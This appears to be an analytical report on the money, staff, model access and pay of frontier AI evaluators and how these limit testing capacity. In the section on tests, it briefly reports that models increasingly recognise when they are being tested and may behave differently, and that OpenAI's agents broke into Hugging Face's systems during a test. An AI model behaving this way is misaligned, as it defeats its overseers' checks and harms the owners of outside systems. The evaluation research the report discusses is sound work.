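Counting tests gives a lower estimate of developers' spending than the one based on staff. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* counts 68 internal tests for every 32 outside ones. If both kinds cost the same on average, developers would spend 68/32 times as much as outsiders, or about $150 million to $510 million. But system cards omit many internal tests, so the comparison below uses the estimate based on staff.

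McAleese's own total for companies was $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It covered all safety research at DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture. The figure is too old to use here because it was based on Anthropic having 164 employees, and the company now has about 5,300.

### The evaluation ratios

An evaluation ratio is spending on evaluation divided by a measure of development spending. The smallest measure used here is the earlier estimate of $390 million for GPT-4.5's final training run, because there are no public estimates for this year's closed models.

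Anthropic's development spending in 2026 was roughly $15 billion by this estimate. The company spent $5.93 billion on computing for training, research and internal use in the first half of the year, which doubles to about $12 billion for the full year. Half of its annualised personnel costs adds about $3 billion. The estimate is probably too low, because Anthropic's computing costs jumped in the third quarter.

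The largest denominator, $84 billion, combines four developers. OpenAI's research computing might cost $27 billion in 2026, by the rough estimate given earlier. Google DeepMind and Meta don't appear to publish comparable figures, so the calculation uses an assumed $21 billion for each, the average of the other two developers.

| Evaluation spending | Share of one final run ($390 million) | Share of Anthropic's development ($15 billion) | Share of four developers' development ($84 billion) |
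|---|---|---|---|
| Outside, low: $72 million | 18% | 0.5% | 0.09% |
| Outside, high: $242 million | 62% | 1.6% | 0.3% |
| With internal testing, low: $472 million | 121% | 3.1% | 0.6% |
| With internal testing, high: $1.84 billion | 472% | 12% | 2.2% |

The highest ratio is about 5,500 times the lowest. Uncertainty about the cost of evaluation accounts for a factor of about 26. The choice of denominator accounts for a factor of about 215, so two people who agree on every sum in this section could still report very different ratios.

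The last column is the fairest comparison, because it compares a year of testing with a year of development at the companies whose models evaluators mostly test. It is still rough, since leaving out Google DeepMind and Meta, for example, would halve the development total and double the ratios for outside evaluation. The middle column compares spending on tests of many companies' models with one company's costs. Under the assumptions above, one developer's internal testing would cost $100 million to $400 million, or 0.7% to 2.7% of Anthropic's development spending.

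### A ratio to avoid

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. AISI's £66 million ($88 million) is about 0.012% of that. This percentage is weak evidence about whether anyone tests models enough.

Capital spending is a poor measure of what frontier models cost to develop. If Amazon spent another $10 billion on data centres for its customers, the percentage would fall, even though there would be no new model to test. Doubling AISI's budget would raise the percentage only to 0.024%, which would seem just as alarming.

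### People

Outside evaluators have between about 170 and 530 staff. The low estimate includes 50 people at AISI (half its technical staff), 30 at CAISI, 32 at METR and 60 at the four evaluators without published budgets. The high estimate includes 200 at AISI, 67 at CAISI, 40 at METR, 25 at Epoch AI and 200 at the other four. Adding 200 to 800 testers inside the developers brings the total to about 370 to 1,330.

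| Evaluation staff | Share of Gemini Ultra's 941 contributors | Share of Anthropic's 5,300 employees | Share of 20,000 people said to work on artificial general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | 18–57% | 3–10% | 0.9–2.7% |
| With developers' testers | 40–142% | 7–25% | 1.9–6.7% |

The last column is the least reliable, because it uses the unexplained figure from the documentary *The AI Doc*.

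The number of outside evaluators equals 3% to 10% of Anthropic's headcount, but spending on outside evaluation is only 0.5% to 1.6% of Anthropic's development spending. The gap is wider in money because developers spend most of their money on chips and pay their staff more than the $300,000 to $500,000 assumed for outside evaluators.

### Errors in adding up

Grants are easy to count twice. FAR.AI, a non-profit that does safety research, won more than $30 million in funding commitments in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). Its supporters include Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Adding FAR.AI's income to those three donors' giving would count their grants to it twice.

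The high total for outside evaluation counts a small amount of money twice, because AISI is one of METR's donors and its donations appear in both budgets. The amount isn't public, but METR accounts for only 8% of the high total. The safest rule is to count money where someone spends it on testing, whatever its source. This would also avoid counting AISI's grants to outside researchers twice.

Grants and budgets also cover different lengths of time. Treating AISI's £240 million as one year's money would make its annual budget look four times as large as it is. Large grants cause the same problem. McAleese cites the $11 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) granted to the Center for Human-Compatible AI in 2021 for five years of work.

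Comparing an institute's budget with the cost of one model is another common mistake. CAISI's $10 million appropriation is 2.6% of the estimated cost of GPT-4.5's final training run, but it pays for tests of many models. CAISI's average spending per evaluation was below $650,000, or less than 0.17% of that estimated cost.

### Published estimates of the whole field

Published totals for AI safety are much larger than the totals above, mainly because they include research that isn't evaluation. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* adds up grants from the main funders and estimates a total of $111.2 million for 2024. Open Philanthropy gave $63.6 million, the Survival and Flourishing Fund $13.2 million, the US National Science Foundation $10 million, OpenAI $9.9 million, and smaller funders the rest. The estimate covers research on risks from advanced AI and excludes work on problems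 such as privacy and fairness. It also leaves out government institutes and companies' own safety teams.

In a table in the comments, a reader estimates spending for the same year at $189 million. The total includes $30 million for AI companies, $20 million for the British taskforce that became AISI, and guesses at larger donations from Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute. The taskforce figure again depends on timing, because the reader had to guess how many years the £100 million the government announced in April 2023 would last.

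*AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest of donors compiled in 2026, lists much higher figures for later years. Its rows add up to roughly $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion expected for 2026. Coefficient Giving alone accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Many of the 2026 numbers are extrapolations. For example, the $350 million for Longview Philanthropy, which mainly advises large donors, is double what it moved in the first half of the year.

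The digest's compiler warns that some money appears in more than one row. Some of it may also not be for AI safety. The digest lists 89 grants worth $35 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in 2025. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area*, which sorted the fund's 89 recipients based on their websites, puts the share for AI at about 86%, so the digest's row seems to include several million dollars for biosecurity and other causes.

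None of these estimates separates out evaluation. Donors don't pay for every independent evaluator in the high total, but if they did, they would spend $147 million, or about 8% of the $1.8 billion. Using the $1.8 billion as a figure for outside evaluation would overstate that spending at least sevenfold.

Staff estimates have similar limits. One count from September 2025 found about 620 full-time workers at 68 active organisations doing technical safety research, and another 489 at 45 organisations working on policy, governance and advocacy. The compiler found organisations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated staff numbers from their websites. The compiler classed only three of the technical organisations, METR, Apollo Research and AISI, mainly as evaluators, with 100 people between them.

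The count includes 50 technical staff at AISI, which now claims more than 100. Critics pointed out that the count missed many academics and Chinese groups, and included everyone at some broad research centres where only a minority work on risks from advanced AI. Its total of 100 evaluators is below the low estimate of 170 used here, partly because it classes CAISI as a governance organisation and Transluce as an interpretability group, which studies the inner workings of models.

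### Has the ratio changed since 2023?

Spending on outside evaluation was tiny in 2023. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants that year included $882,000 for Apollo Research and $325,000 for the evaluations team at the Alignment Research Center, which later became METR. Britain and the United States set up their AI safety institutes around the end of the year, so the ratio of evaluation spending to development spending almost certainly rose between 2023 and 2024.

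Since then, government funding has fallen behind. The table compares the two institutes' combined funding with OpenAI's spending on computing for research and training, the only such series that covers all three years.

| Year | AISI and CAISI | OpenAI's research computing | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $77 million | $5 billion | 1.5% |
| 2025 | $98 million | $9 billion | 1.1% |
| 2026 | $90 million | Perhaps $27 billion | 0.3% |

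The 2024 figure for the institutes is based on a rough average of £50 million a year for AISI, and the 2026 figure for OpenAI is a weak estimate. But if OpenAI spent half that estimate in 2026, the ratio would still be 0.7%, less than half its 2024 level.

By contrast, the published totals for donations to all AI safety work rose about sixteenfold between 2024 and 2026, while OpenAI's research computing grew perhaps fivefold. Part of the rise in donations comes from the digest's broader counting, and the 2026 total is a forecast. Epoch AI's grants nearly tripled between 2025 and 2026, but no complete series exists for independent evaluators, so it's unclear how much of the new money has reached them.

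The number of people working on AI safety has grown more slowly than the developers' staff. It rose from about 400 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2025, or 40% a year, while Anthropic's headcount rose by about 170% in the year to September 2026.

Government funding for evaluation could keep falling relative to development spending even as budgets rise. If the new £120 million lasts three years and comes on top of DSIT's plans, AISI will have £100 million a year, two-thirds more than now. If development spending doubled over the same period, the ratio would still fall.

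## Are testers short of money, or of time, access and adequate tests?

Testing capacity is the number of adequate evaluations that testers can finish in time to inform a decision, such as a developer's choice to release a model or let its own staff use it, or a government's choice to restrict it. Testers need money, skilled people, computing power, time, access to the model and tests that are hard enough. The scarcest of these limits capacity, so extra money helps only if money is the scarcest or can buy more of what is.

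Suppose an evaluator with 12 staff has ten working days to test an unreleased model. The developer's connection allows 200 million tokens a day.

| Input | Available in ten days | Needed per evaluation | Evaluations possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $400,000 | $20,000 | 20 |
| Staff time | 120 person-days | 10 person-days | 12 |
| Usable tests | 8 | 1 | 8 |
| Tokens from the developer | 2 billion | 400 million | 5 |

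The evaluator can finish five evaluations before it reaches the token limit, and doubling its budget wouldn't add a sixth. If the developer doubled the token limit, the evaluator could finish eight before running out of tests. If the developer cut the period to five days, staff time and tokens would both halve, and the evaluator could finish only two.

Real evaluators have some room to adjust. The one in this example could halve the number of attempts at each task and finish eight evaluations instead of five. But the margins of error would widen, and with further cuts the results would eventually be too imprecise to inform the decision.

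### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios in July 2026 that they were getting far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often shared a single connection with other testers and quickly reached its usage cap. These caps matter most for long tests. Ten attempts at AISI's simulated network attack can use a billion tokens, which would take five days on the connection in the example above, or 20 days if four testers shared it equally.

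OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment, then got only four. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Evaluators have an interest in asking for more time, so the standard isn't a neutral measure of what they need. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice.

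OpenAI had reportedly shortened its testing by early 2025. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises a Financial Times report that GPT-4 was tested for six months, while testers had only days for the newer o3. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) repeats the claim from the same report, so it isn't independent confirmation.

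SecureBio had six weekdays to test GPT-5.5 in April 2026, so short testing periods have persisted. But comparing GPT-4's six months with Astra's four days would probably exaggerate the decline, because the six months appear to cover all of GPT-4's testing, while the four days cover only one outside evaluator's access. OpenAI's own staff may have tested Astra for much longer.

OpenAI said in 2025 that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Automation can speed up existing tests, but it helps less when a trial needs human participants or when evaluators have to design a new test to investigate something unexpected.

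Even a longer testing period before release could come too late. Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, has argued that a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. If the important decision is whether to continue training a model or let staff use it, an evaluator that first sees the model a week before release cannot inform that decision.

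### Tests that models have outgrown

METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a human would need for tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. To estimate it, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By spring 2026, it was running out of tasks that the best models couldn't do. Only five of its 228 tasks would take a human 16 hours or more, The Decoder reported when Claude Mythos Preview reached the top of the measurable range. METR called measurements in that range "unstable" and stopped giving precise estimates above 16 hours.

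The problem began with earlier models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). Because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks, METR couldn't put a firm upper limit on its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration in AI progress at the time could have been a statistical artefact.

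Only months before, METR had expanded its tests from 170 tasks to 228, and increased the number that take at least eight hours from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). This made the results much more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the interval fell from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. But newer models soon became too capable for the expanded tests.

METR had measured how long people actually take on only five of those 31 long tasks. Paying experts for three 16-hour attempts at each of the other 26 would mean 1,248 hours, or about $125,000 at $100 an hour. Failed attempts would add to the cost, but $125,000 is only about 1% of the payroll estimated earlier for METR, so experts' wages alone probably don't explain why so few tasks had been measured. Writing good long tasks, and finding qualified people who can spend two full days on one, may be harder than paying for the hours.

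More money could still help. METR says in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that, because its capacity is limited, it may measure a model long after release or skip it. A larger budget could pay for more staff to run the tests and build harder ones, though long cyber and biology tests can be expensive to build.

Some weaknesses in the tests would remain even with unlimited money, which could pay for research but couldn't guarantee a solution before the next model comes out. Lee notes that METR's tasks, like those in most benchmarks, are self-contained and easy to check, while much real work involves other people, changing goals and disagreement about whether the result is any good. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that researchers haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems effectively. She said evaluations get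 less accurate as they move from single models to groups of agents.

Models are also getting better at recognising when someone is testing them. If a model behaves differently under test, a good result is weaker evidence of how it will behave in use. Repeating the test wouldn't fix this, because the model could recognise it every time. However, Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models don't cheat on tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Test results can therefore still be informative, even though they may not predict behaviour in other settings.

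### Access depends on goodwill

Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that evaluators have to stay on developers' "good side" because companies share their unreleased models voluntarily. He attributes short testing periods, limited connections and expensive benchmarks to this. His explanation fits the testing periods and connections well, because the developer decides both. It fits the cost of benchmarks less well, because an evaluator with a legal right to test every model would still have to pay experts to write the tasks.

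Funding has not guaranteed Britain's AISI access to new models. In September 2026, it did not get access to Mythos 5.1, and the White House reportedly asked developers to delay AISI's access to other new models. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before release, according to a letter from its director that ITPro describes.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) say in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that AISI's access returned after 17 days. According to The Indian Express, British ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access more widely, so the exact length of the gap is uncertain. A 17-day gap would be long enough to miss a whole testing period, since SecureBio had Astra for only six calendar days.

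The American centre had agreements with five companies, with about a sixth of AISI's funding. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in agreeing to let the centre test models before release. Nationality and politics explain this difference in access better than budgets do. The American agreements are also voluntary, and the centre has no permanent basis in law.

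AISI can't compel a developer to hand over a model. *Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists this lack of legal power among ten gaps in Britain's safeguards. The committee wants a new regulator, separate from AISI. The regulator would be able to require independent checks of developers' safety claims and delay or prohibit a model's deployment, according to Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

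A British law could set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but it would have less control over what companies do elsewhere. The committee notes that firms in the United States and China, beyond the reach of British law, develop most of the leading models. A developer could also respond to strict rules by releasing its models in Britain later or not at all.

### The halt to CAISSI's reports

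National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was among the White House officials who stopped the American centre's public reports in June 2026. The halt was to last while the administration carried out a new executive order. Some officials saw the instruction as an attempt by Cairncross and his allies to gain more control over model testing, according to people familiar with the matter cited by Hindustan Times.

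The halt was still in force in November. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that CAISI still had no permanent leader, and that officials had recently asked it to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress the centre's findings. Others think closer ties to the president could bring it more attention and perhaps more money.

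Some of CAISSI's joint work does reach the public. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports that in October the company Scale, in partnership with the centre, published DualChem, a benchmark that helps government agencies judge the risks of AI models in chemistry. But a company's benchmark doesn't replace the centre's own reports on how particular models performed.

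If Congress granted the $28 million that the White House requested for fiscal 2027, CAISI could run more tests, but the public might not see the results. The government can use secret results to make decisions, but other evaluators can't check them and customers can't use them.

Even government officials might not act on the centre's results. Before the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre seems to have tested one of them. According to Transformer, those tests apparently had little influence on the decision. Transformer also points out that neither federal officials nor developers are legally required to listen to the centre.

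### Would more money buy better access?

An evaluator with more money might get better terms because it could refuse bad ones. NPR cites a METR disclosure that free computing and access to unreleased models give METR an incentive to stay cordial with developers. If METR could pay for all its own computing, it would depend on them less. A larger team could also do more in a short testing period, for example by having more people read the records of completed attempts at the same time.

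Some developers also want capable testers. AISI's pre-release tests have found dozens of vulnerabilities, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, and developers can fix such flaws before attackers find them. OpenAI urged the US administration to preserve CAISI's power and called for it to have more resources.

However, an evaluator gains little leverage by refusing bad terms while outside testing is optional, because the developer can release the model anyway or find another evaluator that accepts its conditions. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that AI companies "have all the bargaining power". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be.

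The evidence favours Kokotajlo's view, though it comes from only a few cases. METR spends perhaps a quarter as much as AISI or less, yet it has a team of six inside Anthropic with employee-like access. AISI didn't get access to Mythos 5.1 despite its much larger budget. Money may help a tester build the skills and reputation that persuade a developer to cooperate, but the developer still decides whether to do so.

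Money matters more once a developer has granted broad access, because evaluators may then have more material than they can read and too few skilled people to work through it. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, says that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He argues that a team with employee-level access has to keep up with a whole company's internal reviews, incident reports and test results while designing its own evaluations. METR and Redwood Research had this problem when they investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident.

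Even when evaluators have enough people, a developer can restrict what they publish. Under the terms of Apollo Research's current project at OpenAI, quoted by thezvi, Apollo can't publish a finding based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

### New demand for audits

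New laws could give evaluators more secure access, but they will also create more work. Illinois's SB 315 requires yearly audits starting in 2028. The audits may involve reading documents and interviewing staff as well as testing models, so they call for different skills from building a cyber range.

The White House accord's pledge on outside auditors covers six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. Because the accord is voluntary, it's unclear how much work the pledge will create.

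Article 92 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and request access to the model. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can use this power to investigate serious risks, or when a developer's documents don't show whether it complies with the law, but not as a routine check before every release.

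The Commission is already hiring some of the same evaluators that developers and other governments rely on. SecureBio and EquiStamp belong to a group led by FAR.AI that won a Commission contract to monitor how AI affects chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio will spend three years on biological tests, human baselines and quality checks. The contract gives SecureBio income, but its biologists will have less time for other work unless it hires more.

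Australia may add to the demand, though none of its proposals is law yet. In November 2026 its government announced plans to make frontier developers allow independent evaluation and report incidents promptly. Piper Alderman's *Australia's AI Inquiry* (2026) says that a parliamentary committee has since recommended giving evaluators employee-like access to developers' systems. Developers that train models abroad could meet the requirement through other countries' AI safety institutes, so Australia might not have to build a full testing workforce of its own.

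There appears to be no public estimate of how many qualified auditors there are. Andrew Freedman, chief executive of Fathom, a non-profit that promotes independent verification of AI, told NPR that the field has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say that Britain's AI assurance industry has created 12,500 jobs. That is more than 20 times the high estimate given earlier for all outside evaluators, so it must include many people who check ordinary business software rather than frontier models.

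Counting auditors would be easier if someone decided who qualified. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal body to accredit auditors, channel fees from developers that opt in, and assign auditors to companies. Strict rules on conflicts of interest could shrink the pool of auditors at first. Robin Bloomfield, a founder of the British safety consultancy Adelard, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with AI companies during their careers.

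Whether there are enough evaluators depends on how thorough the audits are. The staff estimates in the previous section imply that evaluators outside government employ roughly 90 to 270 people. If each of the accord's six signatories had one audit a year as large as Apollo's project at OpenAI, which took six people four months, the audits would take 12 person-years, or about 4% to 13% of that workforce. If each audit needed 20 people all year, the total would be 120 person-years, which is almost half the high estimate of the workforce and more than the entire low estimate.

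## Do evaluators lose staff to AI developers that pay more?

Developers almost certainly pay more than government institutes, and the White House's science director says this makes testers hard to recruit. There is much less evidence that testers leave to join developers. Several of the best-known people who left the British and American institutes in 2026 cited personal reasons or went to non-profits, and the White House forced one out.

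Some people accept less money for work they think matters more, so a pay gap doesn't prove that evaluators can't hire. Trouble with hiring doesn't prove that staff leave, either, because an institute could take a year to fill a post and then keep the person for a decade.

### The pay gap

The AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* advert, which closed on 30 September 2026, lists five salary levels from £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $194,000). Each salary combines a base with a "technical allowance". At the top level, the base is £74,605 and the allowance is £70,395. The institute also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension, which adds about £21,600 and brings the top package to about £167,000 ($223,000).

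The job is outside the government's standard pay framework for digital and data specialists, but AISI's top salary still stayed the same for at least eleven months. IT Jobs Watch's *Research Scientist*, a copy of an AISI advert from October 2025, also lists £145,000, but with a base of £68,770. By September 2026 the base had risen by £5,835 and the allowance had fallen by the same amount. At the current pension rate, the only gain for someone at the top level was about £1,700 a year in pension contributions.

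Anthropic's personnel costs average about $1.2 million a year per employee, including shares, which is more than five times AISI's top package. That average covers every kind of employee, not just those in jobs similar to AISI's, and a few very large packages may raise it a lot. But a tester who cost Anthropic a third of the average would still receive far more than anyone on AISI's technical pay scale.

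US federal law limits most civil service salaries to a little under $200,000, about the same as AISI's top salary, although agencies can get exceptions for some posts. Non-profits such as METR can set their own salaries if donors provide the money, but they have no shares to offer.

Shares in an AI developer can matter more to its employees than salary. Developers commonly grant shares in instalments over about four years, so someone who leaves after one year may keep only a quarter of them. The shares' value depends on the company's later success, and employees of a private company often can't sell them freely.

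For example, a developer that offered a senior tester a salary of $350,000 and shares worth $1.2 million over four years would be paying $650,000 a year, a little over half of Anthropic's average personnel cost. Over four years, that offer would be worth $2.6 million, compared with about $0.9 million for AISI's top package. The table excludes tax, pay rises and any pension from the developer.

| Share price after the offer | Developer's package over four years | Gap with AISI |
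|---|---|---|
| Falls to zero | $1.4 million | $0.5 million |
| Halves | $2.0 million | $1.1 million |
| Stays the same | $2.6 million | $1.7 million |
| Doubles | $3.8 million | $2.9 million |

If the gap were the same for 100 technical staff, matching the developer's salaries would cost AISI about £9.5 million a year, or 16% of its planned £60 million budget. Matching the shares too, valued at their original price, would raise the cost to £32 million, more than half the budget. AISI could plausibly afford the smaller sum, especially with the extra money announced in October, but the larger one would force deep cuts elsewhere.

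### Can evaluators hire?

Slow hiring, as well as pay, was an obstacle for AISI when it started recruiting. The British civil service normally has to fill jobs through fair and open competition, which takes time. AI researchers were used to starting work about a week after applying, according to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026). The Commission regulates civil service recruitment and can allow exceptions when the needs of the service justify them.

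In 2024 AISI asked for help, and the Commission tried out "Class Approvals". These let AISI appoint a small number of people without the usual competition, within agreed limits on the type of role and how AISI chose candidates. Candidates still had to pass several technical and behavioural interviews. The Commission monitored the appointments, then let AISI make more, and has since extended the approach to other organisations.

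The AI Security Institute (AISI) can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas, according to its *Careers* page. But some posts need security clearance. The two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest usually requires ten. A higher salary wouldn't help a researcher who has just moved to Britain meet those conditions.

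Despite its lower pay, AISI has grown to over 100 technical staff, according to DSIT (2026). Its salary ceiling stayed at £145,000 for at least part of that growth. Cavanaugh and Camilleri also credit the institute with bringing top technical talent into government despite lower salaries, but they cite the Civil Service Commission's article, so their claim isn't independent evidence.

Neither the Commission nor DSIT reports how many candidates turned AISI down or how long posts stayed empty. Growth in staff numbers doesn't show whether AISI lost candidates to developers, because it may have filled its jobs with excellent people and still lost many of its first choices.

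Michael Kratsios of the White House told Congress in July 2026 that the experts needed for testing could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop, he wants CAISI to recruit talented people for "tours of duty", which he said would take resources. His testimony is good evidence that senior officials see pay as an obstacle. But he was answering a question about whether CAISI needed more money, and FedScoop's account includes no figures for vacancies or rejected offers.

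Independent evaluators can sometimes hire researchers away from developers that pay more. Josh Engels left Google DeepMind's safety team for METR in 2026 and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he chose METR because he thought the stakes were so high. His case alone doesn't show how often researchers choose METR over developers.

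### How many people leave?

The usual measure of departures is the attrition rate:

> attrition rate = people who leave during a year ÷ average headcount during that year

If an institute grows from 100 to 200 staff over a year and 15 people leave, its average headcount is about 150 and its attrition rate is 10%. Dividing by the final headcount of 200 would give 7.5% and make a fast-growing institute look better at keeping people than it is. Measuring losses to developers also requires knowing where people went. If three of the 15 joined developers, the institute lost 2% of its staff to them that year.

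There appears to be no public attrition rate for AISI. The closest official figures cover all of DSIT, its parent department, without a separate figure for AISI or the headcount needed to work out a rate. DSIT told Parliament that about 100 people joined and about 30 left in the financial year 2023–24, counting only staff on its payroll (Parallel Parliament, *Question to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology*). In another answer on the same site, DSIT said that 148 people had left since its records began. The annual figures are also old, since AISI was founded partway through that year.

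Departures that make the news are a poor measure of staff turnover. The AI Security Institute had about 200 staff in June 2026, according to its *Director AISI* advert. Four people whose departures from full-time posts became public in 2026 would be 2% of that number. The true rate is almost certainly higher, because junior staff can leave without a public announcement.

Some staff also leave because their jobs are temporary. The Civil Service Commission's *Class Bulk Appointees April September 2025* (2025) lists AISI's Head of Testing as a temporary appointment approved for 24 months. If AISI filled every post for two years and renewed none of them, about half of its staff would leave each year even without offers from developers. AISI doesn't hire everyone this way, but expiring contracts could explain part of a high attrition rate. Kratsios's tours of duty would have the same effect in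 the United States.

Even an accurate turnover rate would be hard to interpret for a small evaluator. METR has 32 technical and operations staff, so each departure adds about three percentage points to its rate. Several years of data, including why people left and where they went, would be more informative than one year's rate.

### From developers to AISI, and out again

The AI Security Institute (AISI) has recruited some of its most senior staff from AI developers. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, previously led the governance team at OpenAI, and its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, previously led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to AISI's *About* page in June 2026. Its technical staff also include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to its advert for the Misuse Red Team.

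Leung and Irving both left those posts in 2026. Leung stepped back at the end of September because of "personal circumstances", according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She stayed on as vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. Irving wrote in *Reflections on AISI* that he was moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He called AISI his favourite job so far and said he would remain an adviser.

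Irving founded Resolution, a non-profit for alignment research, instead of returning to a developer. He took several members of AISI's alignment team with him, including Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, who are on Resolution's founding team. The founders considered joining a developer, which would have given them better access to models. They chose independence partly so that they could speak out if they found alignment harder than expected.

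This was a loss of expertise for AISI, but higher pay at developers doesn't explain it. Pay may have played a part, because an American non-profit with wealthy donors can offer more than a British civil service salary. Resolution aims to raise an initial $100 million to $150 million and to have 40 to 80 full-time staff within two years. It admits that it may add to a shortage of experienced researchers by recruiting the same people as other new organisations. So evaluators also compete for staff with other AI safety organisations, and large donations to one non-profit can make hiring harder for another.

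AISI's leadership was already changing when Irving left. Adam Beaumont was its interim director, and in June 2026 AISI was recruiting for both of its joint leadership posts, director and chief research officer.

Some people move from evaluators to developers. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of what is now CAISI, left soon after the change of US administration in early 2025 and later joined Anthropic. The timing suggests that politics influenced her departure at least as much as pay did.

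### Three departures from CAISI

Collin Burns became CAISI's director in April 2026 and held the post for four days. The administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year*. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising he had once worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time, so it isn't clear whether officials were worried about a conflict of interest or didn't want someone from the company in charge.

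His removal could also make other posts harder to fill. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked at one of the few companies that build them. They may turn down a government job, even at a higher salary, if they could lose it within a week because of a past employer.

Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July after three months. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* notes that the administration gave no reason. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports an official's explanation that everyone had understood from the start that the post was interim. If that is right, Fall's exit is weak evidence about whether the centre can keep its staff.

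NDTV also points out that the administration had left the centre out of some of its biggest decisions on AI. That month the White House had launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies, and CAISI wasn't among the named participants. Having little influence could lead a director to leave, but there is no evidence that this was Fall's reason.

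Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, then took over as acting director. The Commerce Department said in July that it could name a permanent director within weeks, but it hadn't found one by November. Pay may be part of the problem, but the treatment of Burns or the White House's halt to the centre's public reports may also have contributed.

Paul Christiano was the centre's head of safety from 2024 to 2026. His main job is now leading the Alignment Research Center, METR's former parent. He also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls OpenAI, according to the introduction to a lecture series published by Christiano and Wiblin. The introduction doesn't explain why he left government, and it stresses that he doesn't work at OpenAI. He is therefore not an example of a developer hiring away a tester.

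### Conflicts of interest and shared knowledge

Christiano may have a conflict of interest. He is on the OpenAI Foundation committee that oversees safety and security across OpenAI, and he still advises CAISI, which tests OpenAI's models. It isn't clear whether he advises CAISI on those tests.

More junior staff can have conflicts of interest too. Testers who hope to work for a developer have a reason not to anger it with a harsh report. Shares widen the pay gap between developers and evaluators, and testers who have come from a developer may still own some. Those shares could be worth more if the company's next model gets a good report, which can make the testers less independent.

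But banning these moves would deprive evaluators of a lot of knowledge. Someone who has built safeguards at a developer has a good idea of where to look for weaknesses. Experience outside a developer can be just as useful. Irving writes that when he left Google DeepMind, he thought most of the safety research he cared about belonged inside developers, where researchers have better access to models. After two years at AISI, he thinks he was wrong and that outsiders can do much more than he had realised.

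Evaluators also keep some of what departing staff know. Irving and Christiano still advise their former institutes. Evaluators keep the tests and software too, and other organisations can use them. A former tester who joins a developer may improve its internal tests, but the public then has one fewer independent person to check the results.

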